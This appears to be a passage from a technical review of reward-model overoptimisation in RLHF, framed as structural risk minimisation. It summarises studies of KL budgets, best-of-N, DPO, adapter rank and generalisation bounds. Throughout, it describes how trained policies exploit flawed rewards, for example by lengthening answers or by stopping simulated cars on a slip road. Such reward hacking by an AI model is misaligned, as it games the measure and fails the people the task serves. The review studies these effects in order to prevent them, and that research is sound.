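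Two policy sizes are a small sample, and Raychev and colleagues report more mixed results from policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They tested these against two kinds of reward model, one that wrote out its reasoning before choosing the better story and one that gave only a verdict. With the reasoning kind, the true reward of the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, at about step 460. It peaked around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy and around step 130 for the 8-billion one. With the verdict-only kind, larger policies reached higher true rewards without this early decline. Training steps do not measure KL divergence, so the larger policies may just have moved away from the initial policy faster.

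### KL budgets as nested classes

A KL budget limits which policies training can produce, regardless of the number of parameters. Let Π_K be the set of policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. Π₀ contains only the reference policy, and each larger budget gives a class that includes all the smaller ones. If the developer fixes the reference policy before seeing the preference comparisons, these classes form a structure in Vapnik's sense, and choosing K is an SRM problem.

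One of Gao and colleagues' results supports using K to define the classes. When they varied the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the true reward depended only on the divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it worked like early stopping, one of the remedies for overfitting that Demski mentioned. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the true reward. They caution that the result may depend on the training settings.

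Results depend on which policy the classes are centred on, as well as on the size of the classes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that weakening the KL penalty in stages worked better than keeping it fixed, and that measuring the divergence from the latest policy instead of the original one worked better still.

SRM also needs a capacity penalty for each class. Π_K contains infinitely many policies when K is above zero, so counting them is no use, but a standard inequality about KL divergence can take the place of counting. For any quantity f and any t > 0, every policy in Π_K satisfies

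average of f under the policy ≤ (K + log(average of e^(tf) under the reference policy)) / t.

Let f be the amount by which the reward model overrates a response. Suppose that f is normally distributed over the reference policy's responses, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The best choice of t then limits the average of f to at most s√(2K) for every policy in the class. This limit can serve as the penalty, and more comparisons lower it by reducing s.

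In the earlier example with independent errors, a budget of 4 nats allows an average proxy reward of 4.0. The penalty is 2.8, so the true reward is guaranteed to be at least 1.2, and it is actually 2.0. All four values grow in proportion to √K. SRM would therefore choose the largest budget available, which is correct here because further optimisation never lowers the true reward.

Adding the peculiar response changes the answer, because the penalty must then cover policies designed to produce it. A developer who knew the exact distribution of errors would get the best guarantee at about 0.1 nats, which is less than best-of-2. Yet best-of-100, at 3.6 nats, had a higher true reward than best-of-10. The rule is valid but far too cautious, and a real developer would not know the distribution of errors.

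### A ceiling on what n comparisons can achieve

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how the KL budget should depend on the number of comparisons. Its simplified setting has a large universe of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The learner receives n comparisons (M in the paper's notation), chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the upcoming prompt, and then picks a relevant response.

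They prove that no policy within a KL budget K can raise the average true reward above that of the reference policy by more than

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pn))).

The gain is therefore of order √min(K, log n) when p is fixed. The proof has one part for K and one for log n.

The first half uses the KL inequality above, with f as the response's true reward minus the average. The reference policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, so under this policy f is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The gain is then at most σ√(2K), however many comparisons the learner has.

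The second half does not use the budget. The n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, and the learner knows nothing about any others, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. At most about 2pn of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even a learner who knew their exact rewards could do no better than pick the best one, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pn)).

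Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting the budget K near log(pn). A policy with a smaller budget misses gains that the data could support, while a larger budget adds little and risks overoptimisation. They describe p as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. If p = 1, every compared response is a possible answer to every prompt, and if p = 0.01, only one in 100 is.

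| Comparisons | K for p = 1 (nats) | Equivalent N | K for p = 0.01 (nats) | Equivalent N | Highest possible gain for p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 271 | 0 | 1 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2,700 | 2.3 | 26 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 27,000 | 4.6 | 271 | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 270,000 | 6.9 | 2,700 | 3.9σ |

The advice is more specific about how the budget should grow than about where it should start. Ten times as many comparisons justify another 2.3 nats, so N in best-of-N should grow roughly in proportion to n. But the starting point depends on p, which Aouad and colleagues do not estimate, so with 1,000 comparisons the recommended N could be 26 or 2,700.

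They also show that a learner can come close to the ceiling by selecting about √(2n) responses and comparing every pair of them. When K and p√n are large, the gain is then approximately σ√(2 min(K, log(p√n))). Aouad and colleagues describe this gain as within a factor of √2 of the ceiling, but that requires p not to be too small. With p = 0.01 and a million comparisons, the factor is 2. The proof is much weaker for smaller datasets. If p = 0.01, it gives no guarantee below 80,000 comparisons, and the guarantee above that number is at least 15 times smaller than the ceiling.

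The ceiling is low because the rewards in this setting are independent, so a comparison between two responses gives no information about a third that nobody has compared. Real reward models generalise. If the true reward were a weighted sum of ten features, a few thousand comparisons could be enough to estimate the weights, and therefore the reward of every response, fairly well. The second half of the proof would then no longer apply, because a policy could gain by choosing responses that appeared in no comparison. SRM depends on this kind of generalisation within a small class, and the theory leaves it out.

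The theory also does not predict a decline in true reward. The proxy reward in the proof is the posterior mean, which is the expected true reward given all the comparisons. A policy's average proxy reward therefore equals its average true reward, so optimising harder cannot lower true reward on average. True reward levels off once the policy has used all the information in the data. A developer who could compute the posterior mean would need no KL budget. The danger of exceeding log(pn) comes from errors in fitted reward models, which the theorem does not cover.

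### Testing the ceiling

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fitted reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated best-of-N on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average true reward for any N up to 8,192, and they fitted these maxima with a constant plus a multiple of √log n.

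For the smallest model with noiseless labels, a curve in √log n explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward (R²). A curve in log n explained 99.0%, one in √n 80.3%, and a straight line in n 57.1%. Across ten combinations of model size, label noise and optimisation method, the √log n curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%.

The results clearly rule out growth proportional to n or √n, but they barely distinguish √log n from log n. For the smallest model with noisy labels, where about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, log n fitted slightly better. For the two larger models with noiseless labels, √log n fitted significantly better.

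More comparisons bring diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons n from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √log n only from 2.53 to 3.55, a factor of 1.4. The measured gain need not rise by exactly this factor, because the fitted curves include a constant that the theory does not have.

The number of prompts and training updates also grew with the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons and each update used 600, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and allowed one update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and allowed 500 updates. Some of the improvement may come from longer training or more varied prompts. The pairs also did not overlap, whereas the design in the proof compares every selected response with every other.

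The experiment does not test the advice to set K near log(pn). Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find the best N for each reward model, which a developer with only human comparisons could not do. The largest N corresponds to 8.0 nats, so under the theory, the best N keeps growing up to 300,000 comparisons only if p is about 0.01 or less.

Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. Their second optimisation method gave each of the 8,192 responses a weight that grew exponentially with its proxy reward, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Actual training can move a policy towards responses that such a sample does not contain. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

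### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that DPO and related methods overoptimise even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic loss with other functions. They tried seven penalty strengths for each. In place of a gold model, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

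For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described the results well, but a quadratic in d did about equally well. With weak penalties, policies often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then deteriorated, so overoptimisation does not require training on the same comparisons many times.

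The smallest model performed worst. At the same penalty strength, it moved much further from the reference policy than the larger models and began to overoptimise almost immediately. When trained with IPO, the largest model showed little or no overoptimisation. If parameter count measured the capacity that leads to overoptimisation, the larger models should have done worse.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the change in a response's log-probability its length alone could explain. Length explained more in smaller models and under smaller KL budgets, though this does not imply that smaller budgets produced longer summaries. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features, which may mislead it on unfamiliar responses. Restricting the policy class may change which errors a policy learns as well as how many.

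Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to a gap in the DPO loss that appeared in an earlier example. The loss does not determine how much probability goes to responses that nobody has compared. This is also true when comparisons conflict. If one person prefers response a to b and another prefers b to a, a policy that gives each response half the probability minimises the loss, but so does one that gives nearly all the probability to a third response.

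*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) later confirmed the pattern with a gold model. It found that most existing methods overoptimised a summarisation policy when the KL penalty was weak. Among them, only chi-squared preference optimisation, Huang and colleagues' method that penalises poor coverage, avoided this. The paper's own method, which adds importance sampling to DPO, also avoided overoptimisation by keeping the KL divergence low.

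DPO does not quite fit the SRM framework either. Developers usually first train the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses in the comparisons. The centre of the nested classes then depends on the same data that DPO uses to choose a policy, which SRM does not allow.

### Setting the budget from data

Theory supports an intermediate budget. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses soft best-of-N, which picks among N candidates at random but favours those with higher proxy rewards. Its bound has one term for the potential gain and another for the reward model's error. Both terms grow as the preference for high proxy rewards strengthens, so the best strength is intermediate. Finding it requires some information about the error.

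*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses responses with known true rewards to choose N in best-of-N sampling. HedgeTune ranks the responses by proxy reward and measures how the true reward changes along the ranking. It then calculates the average true reward of best-of-N for any N, and chooses the N at which this average stops rising. This applies the held-out approach to choosing a class to the strength of optimisation.

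They state that the true reward can have at most one peak or trough as N grows, which would make the right N easy to find, but it can have both. Suppose that the true reward is 1 for responses between the 40th and 70th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is 0.30 at N = 1, 0.33 at N = 2, 0.04 at N = 10 and 0.63 at N = 1,000. An algorithm that looks for a single turning point could stop at N = 2.

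Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune with a gold model and small reward models fitted to between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. Overoptimisation was more apparent with fewer comparisons and with noisier labels, and tuning the optimisation strength largely prevented it. But in some runs the true reward fell as soon as N exceeded 1, so the best choice was not to optimise. The researchers suggest that a reward model's errors may show up earlier when it has learned from more data. In that case, an optimisation budget based only on the number of comparisons would be too large.

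In this experiment, HedgeTune had true rewards for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend the idea to a weighted combination of several models and set the weights using a few calibration prompts. They tested it on multiple-choice science questions and school mathematics, where true rewards are easy to obtain because, unlike open-ended responses, the answers can be checked against a list of correct ones.

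Choosing a budget by the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons can mislead. Raychev and colleagues compared several checkpoints from the training of one reward model and found that the one with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The reasoning reward models were also more accurate than the verdict-only ones at every size, yet produced worse policies in seven of eight matched settings. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between accuracy and policy quality among models of the same size.

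A budget that is too tight also limits improvement. When Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty with a verdict-only reward model, the weakest penalty gave the best result. The peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on a chess-style scale, while the divergence at the peak rose from about 0.06 to 0.9 nats. In this setting, a developer who kept the budget very small for safety would have lost most of the improvement.

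Developers can collect new comparisons between the optimised policy's responses, refit the reward model on them, and then continue training. This avoids the coverage problem because the comparisons come from the same distribution as the responses the reward model has to score. In gold-model simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from one round to the next, although the gains began to level off after three rounds.

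Developers can also use new comparisons to choose the budget K. They train a policy at each of ten budgets and ask people to compare its responses with those of the reference policy. With 100 comparisons per budget, the finite-class bound implies with 95% confidence that no win rate is overestimated by more than 16 percentage points. This takes 1,000 comparisons in total, almost two thirds of the number of preferences that Wu and colleagues collected from clinicians, and is still too few to reliably distinguish a policy that wins 60% of the time from one that wins 65%.

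## Experiments that restrict the policy

Besides setting a KL budget, developers can shrink the policy class by letting training change fewer parameters. If SRM over parameter counts guards against overoptimisation, policies with few trainable parameters should exploit a flawed reward less than policies with many.

### Network size under hand-written rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. For each flawed reward, they varied the neural network's parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and measured the agents' performance on a true reward they had also defined.

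| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Road traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
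| Epidemic policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Atari game | Rewards survival without shooting, not points | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Counts health risk, not cost | Yes | No |

In the task that rewards average speed, the agent controls cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Small networks merged the cars, which slowed traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road. The more numerous cars on the motorway kept their speed, but the stopped cars never arrived. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put a hospital visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall.

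These results favour smaller networks, but SRM would not have selected them. A hand-written reward has no sampling error, so it corresponds to an unlimited number of comparisons. The capacity penalty would therefore be zero, and SRM would allow the largest network, although larger networks did worse in five of the nine cases.

The safe network size also varied between rewards. Pan and colleagues picked one network with acceptable behaviour as a reference for each of several flawed rewards. For the three traffic rewards they tested on the merging task, these networks ranged from a single layer of four units to two layers of 96. Where the true reward fell suddenly, the fall was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

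Network size may also have affected training more than the range of policies available. Even a very small network could probably represent a policy of always braking, so the small networks may have failed to find this exploit during training. In the Atari task with too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did. In the other Atari task, larger networks flew better and also earned more true reward.

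Evidence from language models is mixed. Gao and colleagues found little difference between their two policy sizes, a result that *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* cites to justify its choice of policy. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the 8-billion-parameter policy that declined early also reached the highest peak. A limit on policy size would have lost that gain, which early stopping would have kept.

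### Low-rank adapters

Developers often fine-tune language models with low-rank adapters (LoRA) to save memory. An adapter leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA,

where r is the rank and α is a scaling constant. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. At rank 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. The adapter can then change the layer's output in only eight directions. Training usually starts with B at zero, so the policy begins as the reference policy.

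A rank-16 adapter can make any change that a rank-8 adapter can. The ranks therefore define nested policy classes, starting with the reference policy alone at rank 0, and SRM could in principle choose among them.

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, studied whether an adapter could replace the KL penalty. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO, using rank-8 adapters with about 0.2% as many parameters as the model. The reward model came from AlpacaFarm, a public research platform, and had been trained on human preferences for about 10,000 instructions. Other language models judged the policy's answers to 805 instructions against those of an older OpenAI model.

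| Policy | KL penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 37.0% |
| Published model, all parameters trained | Standard, negative values set to zero | 46.7% |
| Adapter | Standard, negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| Adapter | Standard | 46.7% |
| Adapter | None | 48.2% |

Removing the penalty did no harm, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the adapter itself keeps the policy close enough to the reference policy. They also found that PPO made answers less factual and that training with an adapter largely prevented this.

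However, they could not train all the parameters without a KL penalty, because that required eight GPUs and they had two. They call this missing control critical. Without it, the result could equally mean that training was too short for any policy to overoptimise. The published model is a poor substitute because it had trained for the equivalent of 40 steps, compared with 100 for the adapters. The differences between the adapter runs are also small. Sampling 805 instructions gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, although comparisons between policies are more precise because all were tested on the same instructions.

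The scaling constant α mattered more than the penalty. Setting α to 1 instead of 64 lowered the win rate by about six points, with the same rank and number of parameters. Both settings define the same policy class, since larger entries in B can make up for a smaller α, but the policy changes at different speeds during training.

### Rank and distance from the reference policy

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, measured how far adapters of different ranks move during training. They trained three language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

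In all three models, KL divergence from the reference policy grew with rank and was about ten times as high at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. Accuracy changed much less. Without a KL penalty, one model improved from 48% to 52% on GSM8K between rank 4 and rank 128, and the accuracy of the other two varied by less than two points across ranks.

They also ran the kind of control that Sun and colleagues lacked, using the smallest of the three models. With all parameters trained, the final reward was 3.0 with a KL penalty and zero without one. With a rank-16 adapter, it was just below 4.0 with or without the penalty.

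This collapse is not overoptimisation, because the reward that the policy was trained to maximise fell to zero, and overoptimisation would have raised it. A learning rate too high for full training could explain the collapse. Rottman and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, but *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that full training works best with about a tenth of the learning rate that suits adapters.

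Rottman and colleagues derive an upper bound on the divergence for a network with a single layer. Apart from an exponential factor, which stays near 1 while the bound is small, it grows in proportion to

(2√r + √d + √k)²,

where d and k are the numbers of outputs and inputs. For a layer with 2,048 of each, going from rank 4 to rank 128 raises this expression by only 43%, far less than the measured increase. The authors present the bound as qualitative intuition. All their results come from one random seed and runs of 300 steps.

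*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports a more abrupt effect in an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on hard mathematics problems. Performance was stable at low adapter ranks, declined at rank 64 and collapsed at rank 128. The collapsed adapters' changes were concentrated in a small fraction of the available directions, so the nominal rank overstated the capacity that training had used. The experiment again used one seed and the same protocol for every rank. When Thinking Machines trained a closely related model on problems from the same collection and chose the best learning rate for each rank, adapters of different sizes and full training progressed almost identically. The collapse may therefore depend on the learning rate rather than the size of the policy class.

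### How few parameters reinforcement learning needs

Limiting the number of trainable parameters guards against exploitation only if it excludes the policies that exploit the reward. In Thinking Machines' experiments, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems, which suggests that even the smallest ordinary adapter excludes very few of the policies that reinforcement learning can find.

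Their explanation counts bits of information. In policy-gradient training, the policy produces an answer and receives a score. The update is

direction that makes the answer more likely × advantage,

where the advantage is how much better the score is than expected. Given the training so far, the direction depends on the policy and the answer but not on the reward function. Only the advantage carries new information about the reward function, and if answers are simply right or wrong, this comes to at most about one bit per answer. One of their experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, and so provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model in that experiment has 3 million parameters, and earlier research suggests that networks can store about two bits per parameter.

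In RLHF, a reward model gives finer scores than a simple right-or-wrong grade. But even if each score carried eight bits, the same experiment would provide only 2.6 million bits, less than the adapter can hold.

Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so 2,000 comparisons provide at most 2,000 bits about what people want. If a policy learns hundreds of thousands of bits about the reward model, most of them must come from other sources, such as the reward model's pretraining and chance effects of its fitting. Some of this information may be useful, because pretraining teaches a model a good deal about good answers, but an adapter with 1,500 parameters per comparison also has ample capacity to learn the reward model's errors.

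Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below rank 1. Their method, TinyLoRA, works as follows:

1. Decompose each weight matrix into directions ordered by strength, and keep the two strongest.
2. Draw a few small random matrices, each of which recombines these directions in a different way, and freeze them.
3. Train only the weights on the random matrices, and add the resulting change to the original weight matrix.
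4. Use the same trained weights in many layers at once.

Training just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, raised the GSM8K score of a Qwen language model with about 7 billion parameters from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Training the model to imitate worked solutions was much less effective with so few trained parameters, reaching 83% with 13 and 84% with 120.

The result holds beyond GSM8K, though less strongly. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and tested on six sets. Average accuracy over the six sets rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion, so 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the full improvement. In this set-up, the same model scored 88% on GSM8K before training, so part of the gain in the first experiment may reflect the answer format or other details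 of testing.

Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, and the Llama models barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer.

If so, the parameter count is a poor guide to how much behaviour can change. A class with 13 parameters is small enough for useful error bounds on a modest sample, yet the policies in it can behave very differently from one another. Morris and colleagues mention a change towards longer answers, which is also a common way to exploit a reward model. If a reward model overrates long answers, a tiny adapter could well produce them.

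Pan and colleagues' networks started with no abilities, so a small network was limited in everything it did. An adapter starts from a capable language model, and a few parameters may be enough to redirect the model's existing abilities. A small adapter may still exclude exploits that require new abilities.

None of these adapter experiments settles how rank affects overoptimisation. Sun and colleagues used a reward model fitted to human judgements but tested only one rank. The studies that varied adapter size on mathematics tasks rewarded correct answers, which leaves a policy much less room to score well while doing badly.

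### Policy classes from simple reward functions

A developer can also restrict policies without limiting the policy network, by restricting the reward class. With a fixed KL penalty β, and a network flexible enough to represent any policy, each reward function r has exactly one optimal policy:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A class of 1,000 reward functions therefore leads to at most 1,000 policies, even if the policy network has billions of parameters. If the developer fits the reward model within nested classes and lets SRM choose among them, the resulting policy classes are nested too.

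This makes the policy class small, but not necessarily safe. The earlier reward model awards one point for every extra 100 words. If the lengths of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 averages 450 words per answer, at a divergence of 12.5 nats. This policy is already too verbose if people dislike answers longer than 400 words. Halving β raises the average to 700 words, but the class still contains the same number of policies because the number of reward functions has not changed. A limit on the reward class therefore does not replace a limit on divergence.

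Swamy and colleagues use this connection to explain why training against a reward model often beats fitting a policy directly to comparisons. They first prove that the two methods have the same solution if the reward and policy classes match and optimisation is perfect. They then prove that if the reward model comes from a smaller set of simple functions, training against it is equivalent to fitting the policy directly within the set of policies that are optimal for those functions. This second result requires a policy network that can represent the optimal policy exactly.

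The experiments all used DPO on a task of summarising Reddit posts. One version trained on the human comparisons. The other, online version drew 25 new summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. The reward model had been trained on the same human comparisons and started from the same network, so the online version had no additional human information. It nevertheless won more often, with GPT-4o as the judge.

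Swamy and colleagues tested their explanation on tasks where judging a summary should be no simpler than writing one. When summaries were two words long, online training raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most. When the true reward was the overlap with a particular human-written summary, online training brought no improvement. Both results fit their explanation, although two-word summaries may also leave less room for improvement.

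They also trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons, and the advantage of online training stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points. One explanation they offer is that fitting finds more complicated reward models as the data increase, which would amount to SRM without an explicit penalty. But they did not measure the complexity of the reward models, and we would also expect a steady gap if complexity did not affect it.

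Shi and colleagues explain why a simple reward can still require a complicated policy. A language model writes one token at a time, and to choose the first token well it must account for the rewards of all likely continuations. In their task with few relevant features, the policy writes two tokens, and the best first token depends on an average over possible second tokens. A developer who shrinks the policy network to match a simple reward may therefore exclude the optimal policy for that reward.

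They tested parts of their theory on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using a gold reward model in place of human judges. In one experiment, they froze the first half of the policy's layers. Training against the gold reward then did better than an online form of DPO, as their theory predicts for a restricted policy class. In another, they fitted reward models and DPO policies to between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. Relative to the DPO policies, the reward models did better as comparisons became scarcer. This supports learning a simple reward first, but it does not show that the resulting policies resist overoptimisation.

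### Policy capacity and the number of comparisons together

SRM predicts that the best policy class grows with the number of comparisons n. Testing this requires varying both the policy class and n, but no published study appears to do so by changing the number of trainable policy parameters.

| Study | Limit on the policy | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Network size | None, hand-written rewards |
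| Raychev and colleagues | Network size | Fixed reward model in the policy-size test |
| Swamy and colleagues | Network size, in a separate test | Varied |
| Shi and colleagues | Half of the layers frozen, in a separate test | 1,000 to 9,000 |
| Aouad and colleagues | N in best-of-N, up to 8,192 | 600 to 300,000 |

Aouad and colleagues come closest, because they varied both the KL budget and the number of comparisons. But they trained no policies, so their results provide no evidence about adapter rank or network size.

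A direct test could use a gold model, adapters of ranks 1, 8, 64 and 256, and reward models fitted to 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 comparisons. Three seeds per combination would require 48 policies, plus runs to find a suitable learning rate for each rank. If SRM over ranks works, the rank with the highest true reward should increase with the number of comparisons. Researchers would also need to compare policies at equal KL divergence. If all ranks then had the same true reward, a low rank would only slow the policy's movement away from the reference policy, and a KL budget would work as well.

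## Error bounds computed for trained language models

A capacity penalty can guide the choice of a policy class only if it is small compared with the errors involved. A bound is vacuous if it allows every possible value, such as a limit of 3 on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. Until about 2017, nearly all the bounds computed for neural networks of practical size were vacuous. Two influential papers argued that the problem was more fundamental than large constants.

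### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image-classification networks on correct labels, then replaced every label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. With the correct labels, both training and test error were low. The networks also fitted the random labels perfectly, but their test error on CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten categories, was then 90%, the same as guessing.

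Networks that can fit random labels get the maximum Rademacher penalty. The penalty is the same for correct and random labels, so it cannot explain why the networks did well on the correct ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this result is hard to reconcile with the classical theory. If the networks effectively belonged to a simple class, their training error would be close to their true error. Random labels force the true error to be high, so the training error would have been high too, but it was almost zero.

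The networks still generalised without explicit restrictions such as weight decay, and usually still fitted random labels well with them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". Weight decay at its usual strength therefore does not define a class small enough for SRM to give a useful guarantee. A full-size reward model could probably also memorise a few thousand comparisons with winners and losers swapped at random.

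### The objection to uniform convergence

One reply is that the penalty should cover only the functions training does return, since it never returns most of those a network could represent. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed examples in which even this narrower penalty is too large to explain generalisation.

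In one example, each input has an informative part and a long vector of random noise. Gradient descent finds a linear classifier with a true error close to zero, but its weights also depend on the noise in the training inputs. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input gives a new dataset that is as likely as the old one, yet the classifier gets nearly all of it wrong. So for almost any dataset, training could have returned a classifier with an error near 1 on that dataset and a true error near 0. A bound on the largest gap between training error and true error across all such classifiers, in either direction, must therefore be close to 1.

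SRM needs to guard only against a true error much higher than the training error, and in this example the true error is lower. The Rademacher penalty is still vacuous here because random signs are symmetric, so it limits the gap in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter also found that several published bounds grew as the training set grew. A developer who used such a bound as the SRM penalty might choose smaller classes as more comparisons arrived.

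*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that these results do not rule out useful bounds when training includes explicit regularisation, a case that matters for SRM.

Penalties based on description length avoid the random-label problem because they depend on the function that training returned, not on the other functions the network could have fitted. A policy that memorises n coin tosses needs a description of about n bits. Its penalty is then at least √(ln 2 / 2), or 0.59, so the bound correctly does not guarantee that it does better than chance.

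### PAC-Bayes bounds

The most general form of this idea is the PAC-Bayes bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a prior P, which is a probability distribution over models. After training, the developer chooses a second distribution Q, which may depend on the data in any way. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)),

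where both averages are over models drawn from Q.

The proof uses the same KL inequality that limited the average error of policies within a KL budget, but applies it to models instead of responses. Let f be 2n times the squared gap between a model's training error and true error. For any model fixed in advance, the average of e^f over possible samples is at most 2√n. Markov's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of e^f over P is at most 2√n/δ. The KL inequality then limits the average of f under every Q at once, and taking the square root gives the bound.

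If P is uniform over |H| models and Q puts all its probability on one of them, KL(Q ‖ P) is ln|H|, and the resulting bound is almost the finite-class bound. If P instead gives each model probability 2^(−b), where b is its description length in bits, the divergence is b ln 2, which gives the description-length form of SRM.

KL(Q ‖ P) compares two distributions over models, whereas the KL budget compares two distributions over responses. Suppose P is uniform over all settings of an adapter with 48 million bits. If Q puts all its probability on one setting, KL(Q ‖ P) is 33 million nats, even if the adapted model behaves exactly like the reference policy. Conversely, if P and Q both put all their probability on one model that answers every prompt with the same rare sentence, KL(Q ‖ P) is zero, but the model's responses are very far from those of the reference policy. *From Approximation to Emergence*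 (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the penalty on responses as keeping the policy near the region where the reward model was trained, but a penalty on models does not keep it there.

A second theorem by Tang and colleagues contains both quantities and extends their bound to policies chosen after looking at the data. The KL divergence between distributions over models affects only the term for sampling error from prompts and responses. The reward model's error is in a separate term, multiplied by the average coverage factor of the policies in Q. Picking one of 20 saved checkpoints gives a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3 nats, which adds only about 0.005 to the sampling error with 10,000 prompts and many responses to each. If the chosen checkpoint exploits the reward model, the resulting error appears only in the reward-model term.

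### Shorter descriptions of trained networks

In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy searched for the Q that minimised the PAC-Bayes bound and obtained a non-vacuous bound for a small network that classified handwritten digits. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Zhou and colleagues then used ordinary compression software to obtain such a bound for a network trained on 1.2 million photographs. A network takes fewer bits to describe if training changes fewer parameters or if the developer rounds each parameter to one of a few values. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Lotfi and colleagues combined both steps with low-rank adapters to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models.

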